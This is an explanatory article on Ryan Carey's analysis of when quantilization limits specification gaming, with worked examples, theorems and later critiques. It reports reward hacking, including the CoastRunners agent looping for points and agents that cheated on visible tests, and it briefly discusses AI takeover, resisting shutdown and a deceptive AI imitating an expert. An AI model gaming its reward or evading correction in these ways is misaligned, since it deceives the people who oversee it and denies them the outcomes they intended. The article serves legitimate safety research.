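# Ryan Carey's analysis of when quantilization reduces specification gaming

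## The quantilizer and the problem Carey set

Quantilization is a way of choosing actions when the designer's reward may be wrong. A quantilizer ranks the actions that a demonstrator, usually a human, might take, and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction instead of always taking the best one. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed the method in 2015. In 2019, Ryan Carey of Oxford University asked when it protects against a badly specified reward.

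Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, split true performance into the reward the designer wrote down and an unknown remainder. If there is a limit on how much the remainder can add, some quantilizer has the best worst-case performance of any strategy. If there is only a limit on how much it can subtract, the best guarantee comes from either copying the demonstrator or maximizing the written reward. If there is neither limit, copying is the only strategy with any guarantee.

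According to LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, an index of posts on that forum, Taylor published two posts, on 28 September 2015 and 9 January 2016, and Carey published his first write-up on 5 February 2019. Taylor's paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", appeared at a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the 2016 AAAI conference. Carey's paper has the header of a full conference paper, but it appeared at *Safe Machine Learning*, a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), held in New Orleans on 6 May 2019. In *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, Krakovna (2019), one of the organisers, counted it among five papers on long-term safety out of 35. She wrote that the quantilizer beat both imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning on every task, but in Carey's results it beat imitation on only one of three.

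### Specification gaming

Specification gaming means scoring highly on the stated reward while doing badly at what the designer wanted. Carey's first example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that learned the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20 percent more on average than human players.

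The learning algorithm worked correctly here, but the reward was wrong. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, who had collected around 60 such cases, pointed out in *Specification gaming* (2020) that a poorer algorithm might never find the loophole, so a correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve. The problem persists, though researchers now mostly call it reward hacking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told AI agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round.

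Clark and Amodei suggested learning from demonstrations as one remedy. Nearly every human tries to finish the race, so an agent that copies humans will try to finish it too. But a faithful copy does only about as well as the people it copies. Taylor's method gives up some of the safety of copying in exchange for a higher score.

### How a quantilizer chooses

The method uses a base distribution D, which gives the probability that the demonstrator would take each action, and an explicit reward U, which is the reward the designer wrote down (the literature also says "proxy reward"). It also uses a fraction q, greater than 0 and at most 1. A q-quantilizer sorts the actions from highest to lowest U, with ties in any order, and selects from the top until their probabilities under D add up to q. It then samples from those actions in proportion to D. An action wholly inside the top fraction gets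 probability D(a)/q, the action at the cut-off gets the remaining probability, and all lower actions get zero.

As an example, suppose a demonstrator takes each of ten actions, numbered 1 to 10, with probability 0.1, and the explicit reward of each action is its number. A 0.2-quantilizer takes action 9 or action 10 with equal probability. A 0.25-quantilizer also includes half of the demonstrator's probability on action 8, so it takes actions 9 and 10 with probability 0.4 each and action 8 with probability 0.2.

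| q | Actions taken | Probability of each | Average explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 to 10 | 0.2 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 9 and 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 or less | 10 | 1 | 10 |

At q = 1, the quantilizer samples from D unchanged, so it is an imitator. As q shrinks, it approaches an optimizer, which always takes the action with the highest explicit reward. In this example, it becomes one at q = 0.1.

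The resemblance holds only among actions the demonstrator might take. Suppose an eleventh action had an explicit reward of 100 and probability zero under D. An optimizer would always take it, but a quantilizer never would, however small its q. Likewise, if no human player ever circles in the lagoon, a quantilizer that samples exactly from the top of human play won't either.

An agent usually has a set of recorded demonstrations rather than D as a neat list. In Carey's version, the agent ranks these demonstrations by explicit reward and learns to imitate the top fraction.

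### The limit on hidden costs

The case for quantilizing rests on a limit on the probability ratio, which is the probability that a strategy takes an action divided by the probability that the demonstrator takes it. For a q-quantilizer, this ratio is never more than 1/q.

To prove it, write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Above the cut-off Q(a) is exactly D(a)/q, and below the cut-off it is zero, so only the cut-off action itself, m, needs an argument. The quantilizer goes down the list until it has covered probability q, so m and the actions above it have at least that much between them:

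D(m) + D(all actions above m) ≥ q

Dividing by q and rearranging gives

D(m)/q ≥ 1 − D(all actions above m)/q

The right-hand side is the leftover probability that m receives, which is Q(m). So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.

Now suppose that each action has a hidden cost c(a), zero or more, which the explicit reward omits. The expected cost under the quantilizer is

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × (expected cost under D)

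so no such cost can grow more than 1/q-fold. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's article, puts it in figures: a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most 10 times as much in expectation as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

In the ten-action example, suppose action 10 has a hidden cost of 5 and the other actions have none. The demonstrator's expected cost is 0.5 and the 0.2-quantilizer's is 2.5, which is five times as much and the most the bound allows. If action 3 had the hidden cost instead, the quantilizer would incur none, so the bound describes the worst case and the usual cost can be much lower. The proof requires c(a) to be non-negative, so it does not cover hidden benefits, which are negative costs. A quantilizer can lose all of a hidden benefit by excluding the actions that provide it.

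MIRI presents quantilization as a way to formalize satisficing, the policy of settling for a good-enough result. An old worry about satisficing is that an agent might decide the easiest way to get such a result is to build a maximizer and run it. A quantilizer could do that too, but the same inequality limits how often. If human demonstrators would build a maximizer in one case in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer would do so in at most one case in 100,000. Whether that is rare enough depends on how bad the outcome would be.

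### Why no other strategy does better under the limit

An imitator also keeps every probability ratio below 1/q, so this limit alone is no reason to prefer a quantilizer. Taylor further showed that no strategy within this limit gets more explicit reward than the q-quantilizer.

A strategy divides a total probability of 1 among the actions, and the limit caps each action's share at D(a)/q. The best strategy under this limit fills the best action up to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does. In the example with q = 0.2, each cap is 0.5, so actions 9 and 10 receive all the probability.

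For a proof, let S be any other strategy within the caps and let M be the explicit reward of the cut-off action. Since Q and S both add up to 1, subtracting M from every reward leaves the difference between them unchanged:

E_Q[U] − E_S[U] = Σ (Q(a) − S(a)) × (U(a) − M)

Here E_Q and E_S are averages under the two strategies. Above the cut-off, Q(a) is at its cap, so neither bracket is negative. Below the cut-off, Q(a) is zero and U(a) is at most M, so neither bracket is positive. The product of the brackets is therefore at least zero in both cases, and it is zero for the cut-off action. The sum is then also at least zero, so S does no better on average than the quantilizer.

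Capping probability ratios is the only way to cap every possible hidden cost. If a strategy takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the demonstrator, and a hidden cost falls on that action alone, then the strategy's expected cost is more than 1/q times the demonstrator's. So a designer who has no idea where the hidden costs lie, and who insists that none of them exceed 1/q times the demonstrator's in expectation, can do no better than a q-quantilizer.

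All this applies to a single choice. MIRI notes Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the ten-action example shows how that can happen. Suppose the agent chooses twice, using a separate 0.2-quantilizer each time. The demonstrator picks action 10 both times with probability 0.01, and the agent does so with probability 0.25, or 25 times as often. If only that pair leads to disaster, the agent's expected cost is 25 times the demonstrator's, rather than five times. Ranking and sampling whole pairs of choices restores the factor of five but lowers the average reward.

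### The robust reward problem

Taylor's inequality covers costs that the designer forgot. A reward can also err the other way and undervalue an action, and Carey wanted a framework with room for both. In what Carey calls a robust reward problem there is a set of actions A, an explicit reward U, a base distribution D that comes from human demonstrations, and a set of possible implicit rewards. An implicit reward I assigns each action a number, positive or negative, for the part of performance that the explicit reward leaves out. True performance is the sum of the two:

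U*(a) = U(a) + I(a)

The agent does not know which implicit reward in the set is the real one. It chooses a strategy S, which is a probability distribution over A, and then draws one action from S. For a task with many steps, Carey treats a complete policy as one "action" and takes U and I as totals over the whole episode, so the ranking applies to whole policies. In the boat race, U would be the game score, and I would be a large negative number for any policy that never finishes the course.

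Without some restriction on I the problem is hopeless, because I could make any action as bad as one likes. Carey's restriction concerns the demonstrations. They are k-adequate, for some number k of zero or more, if the average implicit reward under D is at least −k:

E_D[I(a)] ≥ −k

Adding the average explicit reward to both sides shows that the demonstrator's true performance falls short of their explicit reward by at most k on average. Carey's reason for the condition is that a good teacher may leave something out of the reward, but must then show it in the demonstrations. For example, someone who asks a robot to tidy a room quickly and forgets to mention the vase still teaches it something about the vase by tidying without breaking it. The condition fails if the teacher regularly breaks vases and the reward doesn't penalize it.

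With the hidden loss of 5 on action 10, I is −5 for that action and zero for the rest. Its average under D is −0.5, so the demonstrations are 0.5-adequate. They would be equally adequate if I were −0.5 for every action, or −2.5 for each of actions 9 and 10. The agent cannot tell these three cases apart, but an optimizer loses 5 in the first and 0.5 in the second, while an imitator loses 0.5 in all three.

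Carey therefore judges a strategy by its guarantee, the lowest expected true performance it can have over every implicit reward that the assumptions allow. The goal is to find the strategy whose guarantee is highest:

max_S min_I E_S[U(a) + I(a)], where I is in the allowed set and E_D[I(a)] ≥ −k

It is as if an opponent saw the agent's strategy first and then chose the most damaging I that the demonstrations permit.

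Taylor had used a similar opponent in January 2016, with one important difference. She assumed that the explicit reward was close to the truth on average under D, and she counted errors in both directions towards the total, whereas Carey's condition lets them cancel. Suppose action 10 is secretly worse by 100 and action 1 secretly better by 100. The average absolute error is then 20, which is a serious error in the reward under Taylor's assumption. But the average implicit reward is zero, so by Carey's definition the demonstrations are adequate even with k = 0. The hidden harm and benefit cancel for a demonstrator who takes both actions equally often, but a 0.2-quantilizer takes action 10 half the time and never takes action 1. The possible harm depends on how large the hidden benefits are allowed to be.

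## When the guarantee holds and when it fails

The best strategy depends on how large the hidden benefits and losses can be. Carey considers an implicit reward I with an upper limit, with a lower limit, and with neither. If the demonstrations in the ten-action example are 0.2-adequate (k = 0.2), the imitator is guaranteed at least 5.5 − 0.2 = 5.3, whatever the limits on I.

### Hidden benefits have an upper limit

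Suppose that no action is better than its explicit reward by more than some number c, while it may be worse by any amount. The boat race fits this description with c = 0 if finishing the course adds nothing beyond the game score. Taylor proved the guarantee for c = 0, and Carey's Theorem 5 extends it to any c of zero or more:

E_Q[U*] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − (1 − q)c/q

The proof treats the shortfall c − I(a) as a cost. The 1/q bound applies because I(a) is never above c, so the shortfall is never negative. The average shortfall is at most c + k under D, so it is at most (c + k)/q under the quantilizer. Subtracting that from c gives the last two terms of the guarantee. The term with c is the loss from discarding actions that might have had hidden benefits.

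Theorem 6 shows that no strategy has a higher guarantee than the best quantilizer. Any strategy has an action whose probability ratio is highest, say 1/q. An opponent can give every other action the full hidden benefit c and assign this action all the loss that k-adequacy permits. The strategy then suffers exactly the hidden loss in Theorem 5, and its explicit reward is no higher than the q-quantilizer's, so its guarantee is no higher either. If the strategy might take an action that the demonstrator never takes, k-adequacy doesn't limit the loss from that action. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the eleventh action, which has an explicit reward of 100, would leave the agent with no guarantee.

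| q | Average explicit reward | Guarantee if c = 0 | Guarantee if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitator) | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.2 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 8 | −1 |

With c = 0, the worst case for the 0.2-quantilizer is a loss of 2 on action 10 and none elsewhere. The demonstrator loses 0.2 on average and the quantilizer loses 1, which leaves 8.5. If each action can have a hidden benefit of up to 1, actions 1 to 8 can add 0.8 to the demonstrator's average. This offsets much larger losses on actions 9 and 10, and the best choice moves to q = 0.5.

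### Choosing q

Theorem 6 leaves open which q is best. Carey does not give a formula, but one can derive a rule from Theorem 5. Let T be the sum of D(a)U(a) over the part of the distribution that the quantilizer keeps. The guarantee G then satisfies

G − c = (T − k − c)/q

Now extend the quantilizer slightly down the list, adding probability δ at explicit reward u. The right-hand side becomes (T + δu − k − c)/(q + δ), which is a weighted average of the old value and u. It rises if u is greater than G − c and falls if u is smaller. So it pays to keep adding actions until the next one has an explicit reward no higher than G − c. Calling that threshold M and rearranging gives

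E_D[max(U − M, 0)] = k + c

To find M, a designer would start at the highest explicit reward the demonstrator gets and lower M until the average excess over M, counting actions below M as zero, reaches k + c. The quantilizer keeps the actions above M, and its guarantee is M + c. For c = 0, M is 8.5, because actions 9 and 10 exceed it by 0.5 and 1.5, which averages 0.2 over all ten actions. For c = 1, M is 5.6, so the quantilizer keeps actions 6 to 10 and its guarantee is the 6.6 in the table.

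Under this rule, imitation is best if k + c is at least E_D[U] − min U, where min U is the lowest explicit reward among the demonstrator's actions, because the threshold then falls to the bottom of the list. In the example, that requires k + c to be at least 4.5. Always taking action 10 is best only if k + c is 0.1 or less.

In his first write-up, *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey argued that when c = 0, imitation would be best for many reward functions. Quantilization would do better if there was a "sweet-spot" of fairly common actions that did much better than imitation. By the rule, some quantilizer has the better guarantee whenever k is below E_D[U] − min U, which is a weaker condition than having a sweet-spot. But the gain may be tiny, for example if the quantilizer can safely drop only one very rare and very bad action.

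His remark is a good guide to when the gain is large. Suppose a demonstrator takes an action with an explicit reward of 5 in 99% of cases and one with an explicit reward of 10 in the other 1%, with k still 0.2 and c = 0. Imitation guarantees 4.85, while always choosing the better action guarantees only 10 − 20 = −10. If the demonstrator took the better action in 10% of cases instead, always choosing it would guarantee 8, compared with 5.3 for imitation.

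In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski liked that quantilization makes it safe to optimize harder when there is greater certainty about the utility function. The rule quantifies this, since a smaller k + c means a higher threshold and a smaller q. Demski argued more broadly that averaging over many candidate reward functions doesn't make unlimited optimization safe, because the average is also an imperfect reward, and its highest-scoring action may be terrible by the correct standard.

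### Hidden losses have a limit

Theorem 7 covers the reverse assumption, that no action is worse than its explicit reward by more than c, while hidden benefits can be any size. In this case, an optimizer guarantees max U − c and an imitator guarantees E_D[U] − k. The optimizer doesn't need the demonstrations. With c = 3, it could even take the eleventh action and be sure of at least 97.

A quantilizer that leaves out at least one action entirely guarantees only its average explicit reward minus c. For example, with q = 0.2 and c = 3, the opponent can put a loss of 3 on each of actions 9 and 10 and a benefit of 0.5 on each of the other eight. The demonstrator's average implicit reward is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, so the demonstrations are 0.2-adequate. The quantilizer takes only actions 9 and 10, so it loses 3. Without the benefits on the other actions, k-adequacy would have limited its average loss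 to 1.

| Strategy | Guarantee if c = 3 | Guarantee if c = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer, choosing among the ten actions | 7 | 4 |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 5 | 2 |
| Imitator | 5.3 | 5.3 |

If a quantilizer incurs the full loss of c, choosing the highest available explicit reward adds no further loss, so the optimizer always does at least as well. Whether the optimizer or the imitator does better depends on whether c is above or below 4.7.

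Carey's Theorem 8 is meant to show that no strategy beats the better of these two extremes, but as printed it is too strong. It states that for any strategy, some allowed implicit reward limits the strategy's performance to at most E_D[U] − k and also at most max U − c. With c = 3, that would cap every strategy at 5.3, but by Theorem 7 the optimizer is guaranteed 7.

The slip is in the last line of the proof. Carey splits any strategy into a share λ that copies the demonstrator and a remainder that leaves out at least one of the demonstrator's actions. He then finds an implicit reward for which performance is at most

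λ(E_D[U] − k) + (1 − λ)(max U − c)

This is a weighted average of the two guarantees, and Carey concludes that it "cannot be greater than either". But a weighted average can exceed the smaller of two numbers, and only the larger is a limit. An agent that tosses a fair coin between imitating and optimizing guarantees 6.15 when c = 3, for instance, which is above 5.3 but below 7. The corrected cap still supports Carey's conclusion that the best guarantee belongs to one of the extremes. (His construction needs c to be at least k. If c is smaller, the limit on losses makes k-adequacy redundant and the optimizer wins.)

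Carey's abstract describes this as the case where the proxy reward underestimates performance, which is a little misleading. If the explicit reward never overstated performance, c would be zero and the optimizer would have the best guarantee. Imitation can do better only because, under a limit of −c, the explicit reward can still overstate performance by up to c.

A designer may not be able to know such a limit. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, rejected definitions that require the gap between proxy and true reward to stay below a constant in every state. They found that in many realistic cases of reward hacking the gap could be arbitrarily large in some states.

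Carey gives no theorem for an implicit reward with limits on both sides, but the higher of a quantilizer's two guarantees still applies. If hidden benefits are at most 1 and hidden losses at most 6, the 0.5-quantilizer is guaranteed at least 6.6, compared with 5.3 for the imitator and 4 for the optimizer. Lowering the limit on losses to 3 raises the optimizer's guarantee to 7, the highest of the three. So quantilization can still have the best guarantee when losses are limited, if the limit on benefits is low enough.

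### No limit in either direction

If implicit rewards can be of any size and sign, the imitator is still guaranteed 5.3 (Theorem 9), but no other strategy has any guarantee (Theorem 10). A strategy that differs from D must take some action more often than the demonstrator does and another less often. The opponent can give the first action a hidden harm and the second a hidden benefit, in amounts that cancel under D. They don't cancel for the agent, and because the opponent can scale up both amounts without limit, the agent's loss has no limit either.

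For the 0.2-quantilizer, let actions 9 and 10 each have an implicit reward of −L, and let the other eight each have +L/4. The demonstrator's average is

0.2 × (−L) + 0.8 × (L/4) = 0

so the demonstrations are adequate for any k, however large L may be. The quantilizer's true performance is 9.5 − L. That is −0.5 if L is 10 and −90.5 if L is 100, while the demonstrator gets 5.5 in both cases.

A milder q does not help. Suppose an agent copies the demonstrator except that it moves one percentage point of probability from action 1 to action 10. Its average explicit reward rises by 0.09. If action 10 has a hidden loss of L and action 1 a hidden benefit of L, the agent loses 0.02L on average, which outweighs the gain when L exceeds 4.5. The guarantee therefore holds only for exact imitation, which an agent never quite achieves by learning from a finite set of recordings.

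Taylor described this danger in 2015, before Carey proved a theorem about it. She suggested that most ordinary human actions might be either very good or very bad because of "butterfly effects", the large and distant consequences of small acts. Their expected harm would then be high, but an equally high expected benefit would cancel it. A quantilizer might keep most of the harm but lose the benefit. MIRI listed this among the method's known weaknesses when it announced her paper. In his first write-up, Carey cites the same worry as a reason to treat the implicit reward as unlimited when an AI system is meant to act autonomously on any kind of task.

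Theorem 10 is about the worst case, though, and butterfly effects need not produce it. If an action's distant consequences are unrelated to its explicit reward, the top fifth of actions will on average have distant consequences no better or worse than the rest. The quantilizer then loses its guarantee but performs no worse on average. Harm occurs if high explicit reward and hidden damage go together, as they do when a high score comes from a shortcut.

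### Net error and total error

Both failures of quantilization, with a limit on losses alone and with no limits, depend on the cancelling that k-adequacy permits. Taylor's condition of January 2016 does not permit it:

E_D[|I(a)|] ≤ k

Under this condition, the usual bound limits the average absolute error under a q-quantilizer to k/q. Its implicit reward is therefore at least −k/q, which guarantees E_Q[U] − k/q whatever the sign of the implicit reward. This matches Carey's guarantee for c = 0, with the same best q and the same value of 8.5 in the example. Hidden benefits no longer help the opponent, because they use up part of the error allowance and don't permit a loss elsewhere. In the pattern with −L and +L/4, the average absolute error is 0.4L, so L can be at most 0.5. Taylor also let the agent do nothing, at a value of zero, and showed that it should act only if the best quantilizer's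 guarantee is positive.

The proof works under a weaker assumption than Taylor's. It is enough to limit the demonstrator's average hidden loss, counting every hidden benefit as zero so that benefits can't offset losses.

Taylor's condition is harder for a designer to check than Carey's, which can hold for a demonstrator who simply does well overall. For Taylor's, the designer would have to know that the explicit reward is close to the true reward on most of what the demonstrator does, and that large errors are rare. If people's ordinary actions have large butterfly effects, Taylor's k is enormous and the guarantee is valid but worthless.

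More recent work uses a different restriction. Laidlaw and colleagues require the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation r over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. That rules out the pattern above once L passes 8.25, because the correlation between U and U* is then negative. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, asked a question very like Carey's: which policy has the best worst case over every true reward with a given correlation, mean and variance under the base policy? They proved a lower bound on the improvement over the base policy, which for a single choice is

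r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

Here P is the strategy's average proxy reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under D, and χ² is the average squared probability ratio under D, minus 1. The result is in standard deviations of the true reward. In the ten-action example, the 0.2-quantilizer has P = 1.39 and χ² = 4. It improves on the demonstrator by at least 0.63 standard deviations when r = 0.9, but could be 0.55 standard deviations worse when r = 0.5.

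A quantilizer is not generally the best strategy under this restriction. Suppose an agent instead takes action n with probability (n − 1)/45, so that it never takes action 1 and takes action 10 one time in five. Its probability ratios rise linearly with the explicit reward, which makes χ² equal to P² and removes the penalty in the formula. Its improvement is exactly 0.64r standard deviations, or 0.32 with r = 0.5, whatever the hidden rewards are. Taking only the top fraction is the right response to hidden losses that an opponent can concentrate on a single action. If the designer knows something else about the error, such as a correlation, a more gradual preference for high-scoring actions can be safer.

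### Noticing forgone benefits

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized Carey's first write-up in a March 2019 newsletter, was not very worried about benefits that a quantilizer might forgo. He argued that people could notice the loss, turn the quantilizer off, and add the missing benefits to the explicit reward. They could not do this for benefits they didn't know about, but Shah thought that was acceptable.

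His repair can work even if nobody discovers the harmful actions. In the pattern with −L and +L/4, let L be 16. The 0.2-quantilizer samples from actions 9 and 10, and its average true reward is 9.5 − 16 = −6.5. Suppose people notice that actions 1 to 8 each have a benefit of 4 and add it to the explicit reward. Actions 7 and 8 now score 11 and 12, above action 10, so the quantilizer samples from those two instead and its average true reward rises to 11.5.

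But the repair comes after the quantilizer has run, so it can't help with harm that people cannot undo. Shah's concession about unknown benefits also matters more than it seems to, because in Carey's cases the unknown benefit conceals an unknown harm in the demonstrations, and the quantilizer can take the harmful actions up to 1/q times as often as the demonstrator did. People might reasonably accept losing a benefit they never knew they had if that were the only loss. Butterfly effects are the hardest case for Shah's reply, since people could seldom trace either the benefit or the harm to the action that caused it.

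## What the demonstrations must be like

In his first write-up, Carey listed four conditions that a real task must meet for quantilization to be worth using. Doing modestly better than the demonstrator must be enough. The demonstrator must put everything important into either the reward or the demonstrations. The system must not make huge, unseen benefits rarer. The reward must rise steeply enough among the demonstrator's actions to justify quantilizing rather than imitating. Carey did not know whether any realistic and important task met all four conditions, and thought that experiments would have to settle it.

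His theorems deal with most of this. K-adequacy makes precise the requirement that reward and demonstrations together leave nothing out, the limit c covers unseen benefits, and the threshold rule shows how steep the reward must be. How much the quantilizer improves on the demonstrator depends on the base distribution. The factor of 1/q that Carey used to describe the modest improvement measures how selective the agent is, not how well it performs. A 0.01-quantilizer does about as well as the demonstrator's best try in a hundred, so it will fail at the task if that try would.

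### Actions nobody demonstrates

Since a quantilizer takes only actions that the demonstrator might take, it can't discover a new strategy, and no other algorithm could do so and keep the guarantee. When actions vary continuously, staying within the demonstrator's range isn't enough to keep the guarantee. Suppose the demonstrator picks any number from 0 to 10, all equally likely, and the explicit reward is the number itself. An agent that always picks exactly 9.7 stays within that range, but the demonstrator has probability zero of picking exactly 9.7, so an opponent can put an unlimited loss on it without changing the demonstrator's average. A 0.2-quantilizer picks anywhere between 8 and 10, so it also has probability zero of picking exactly 9.7. An agent that picks from a band of width 0.1 is 100 times as likely as the demonstrator to land in any given part of that band. Carey pointed out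 that the problem with always picking 9.7 affects any algorithm that settles on one action by maximizing a weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations. All the published combinations of reinforcement learning and imitation that he knew of used such a sum.

Real losses are seldom confined to a single point. If 9.7 is disastrous, 9.69 probably is too, and some of the demonstrations will show that. With the additional assumption that hidden losses vary smoothly, a designer could use a narrower band than the worst case permits.

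### Demonstrators who always do the same thing

Quantilizing also needs a demonstrator whose behaviour varies. The demonstrator in the earlier example usually takes an action with an explicit reward of 5, and takes a better one, with a reward of 10, in only 1% of cases. A 0.1-quantilizer takes the better action only a tenth of the time, since 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. Its average explicit reward is 5.5, barely above the imitator's 5.05, and its guarantee is 3.5, below the imitator's 4.85.

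Better machine learning may make this worse. In a comment on Shah's newsletter, a reader asked where the base distribution comes from. A very good model of a person might predict with near certainty what they will do in a given situation, which leaves the quantilizer nothing to choose between. A poor model would spread its predictions more widely, but the spread would reflect the algorithm rather than the person. The person could deliberately act at random to help, but the reader didn't see how they would do this.

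Shah replied that he had no great answer, but he suggested predicting the person's choice under many slightly different starting conditions: with the options in another order, in a warmer or colder room, or just after the person has thought of some random words. He reasoned that people often miss a plan because it didn't occur to them, not because they judged it bad, so small nudges might bring up plans they could easily have thought of. He conceded that any nudge can do harm in the worst case. For instance, changing the room's temperature leads to worse decisions about wearing a jacket.

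Nudging also changes what the designer has to know, because k becomes the average hidden loss of a nudged person, and the designer has seen much less of how nudged people behave. Gentle nudges keep that loss close to that of a person who isn't nudged, but they add little variety. Another reader proposed doing without the human and weighting each action by a measure of its impact on the world. That would add plenty of variety, but the guarantee would then require the average hidden loss under those weights to be small, and no demonstrator's record would be evidence that it is.

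### Human actions or all possible actions

When the base distribution comes from human demonstrations, quantilization chooses at random from the best 1% of things that a person might actually do. Some critics treat it as a random choice from the best 1% of everything possible. One objected that if we ranked every arrangement of the Earth's atoms by our values, most of the top 1% would still be worth very little. That objection is fair if the base distribution is uniform.

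A forum user called itaibn0 made a sharper objection in 2021, arguing that a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a constant. If q is one in a million, that is about 20 bits, or twenty yes-or-no choices.

The optimizer does at least as well as the quantilizer because it can pick from a fixed pseudo-random list of strategies. About one in a million is in the top millionth, so the first of these probably appears within the first few million entries, and the optimizer can specify its position with a few more than 20 bits. Conversely, only about two million strategies can be written in 20 bits or fewer. If the base distribution gives short strategies a reasonable share of the probability, the best of them has a probability of at least one in several million, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q will do at least as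 well as the optimizer. itaibn0 counted quantilizers as a failure because MIRI had already considered controlling AI systems by restricting their output and was not satisfied with the idea.

The comparison is a good measure of how much power a quantilizer gains from selection, but it covers only scores on the stated goal. The case for quantilizing is about hidden losses, which depend on what is in the list. If the list contains random computer programs, 20 bits may be enough to pick one that starts a dangerous optimizer, whereas a list of plans that a person might have made contains harmful plans only as often as people make them. An optimizer that searches a fixed list also picks the same plan every time, so an opponent who knows the list can put the whole hidden loss on that plan. A quantilizer prevents this by choosing its plan at random.

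The base distribution matters just as much to a result about power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that many decision-making methods, including quantilizing, tend to favour options that keep more outcomes open. In their simplest example, Pac-Man can go left and die at once, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and a maximizer survives in four of them.

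For quantilizers, their theorem assumes a uniform base distribution over the available outcomes. With q = 2/3, the quantilizer picks at random between the best two outcomes. It always survives under two of the six assignments and has an even chance under the other four, so death is never more likely than survival. With q = 1, it ignores the utilities and picks at random among all three outcomes. Two of these involve survival, so it survives two times in three under all six assignments, and this tendency comes from the base distribution.

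Human demonstrations make some outcomes more likely than others. If demonstrators would resist being stopped in one case in a thousand, a 0.1-quantilizer does so in at most one case in a hundred, however many outcomes resistance would open up. So Turner and Tadepalli's theorem is a reason not to quantilize over a uniform distribution, but it does not apply to a quantilizer that samples from human behaviour. People do seek money and influence, though, and if the explicit reward favours plans for gaining them, the quantilizer can make such plans up to 1/q times as common as they are in the demonstrations.

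### Language models as the demonstrator

Nobody can write down the probability of every plan a person might make. Taylor suggested training a generative model on human actions instead, and Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) examines how that would work with a language model. The designer would prompt the model to describe how a good person would accomplish the task, draw many answers and keep one of the best.

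Jermyn concluded that the quantilizer adds little, because whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous. A single answer is about as good as a random good person's. It is very unlikely to lead to a takeover of the world or to solve a problem in quantum chemistry, because both are rare under the base distribution. Selecting from many answers might yield the work of a brilliant biologist on the best day of their life, or the work of a deceptive AI pretending to be such a biologist. The method also uses a lot of computing power, since a 20-bit gain takes about a million samples, and Jermyn thought that training a larger model for longer would probably be a better use of it.

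The prompt also weakens the guarantee. Carey later remarked that models like GPT-3 can count as quantilizers because they generate human-like text, but with a very low q, equal to the likelihood that a human would write the prompt. A prompt rules out every text that begins differently and scales up the probability of the rest. If one human text in a billion begins with the prompt, each such text becomes a billion times as likely, and keeping only the top tenth of the answers raises the factor to ten billion. The designer can leave the prompt out of this calculation only by using the model's answers to it as the base distribution, and must then know that those answers have a small hidden loss on average.

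One commenter replied to Jermyn that quantilizing was meant to be safer than systems that are not generative models, on tasks that need little filtering and with training data that is actually safe. It was never meant to make generative models safer. The commenter thought unsafe training data was a much bigger problem than the trade-off between power and safety. The extra computation for sampling might be avoidable, for example by training a second model on the filtered answers.

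Carey's Theorem 5 requires adequate demonstrations and a limit on hidden benefits, but it doesn't require a limit on hidden costs. This differs from another commenter's claim that the guarantee relies on an upper limit to the hidden cost of each action. Jermyn doubted that useful limits of that kind exist.

A third proposed feeding the model's answers back into its training, so that its standard for a fairly good biologist rises over time. Jermyn found this somewhat better than asking directly for superhuman work, but thought there could well be a continuous path from an average human to a dangerous model. Repeated training could quickly weaken the guarantee. If each round trained the model only on the top 5% of its previous answers, harmful answers could become 20 times as common after one round and 400 times as common after two.

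### Many decisions in a row

Ratios multiply in the same way when an agent quantilizes each step of a task separately, as the ten-action example showed for two choices. Over n steps, the worst-case cost can grow by a factor of (1/q)ⁿ. For q = 0.5, that factor is more than 1,000 after ten steps.

In Taylor's example, an agent plays two games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that amount as its reward. The base distribution is uniform. With a separate 0.125-quantilizer for each game, the hidden cost can be 64 times that of the base distribution. A single 0.125-quantilizer over pairs of numbers, which picks from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, limits the hidden cost to at most eight times that of the base distribution, but the average total reward falls from 1.875 to 1.67.

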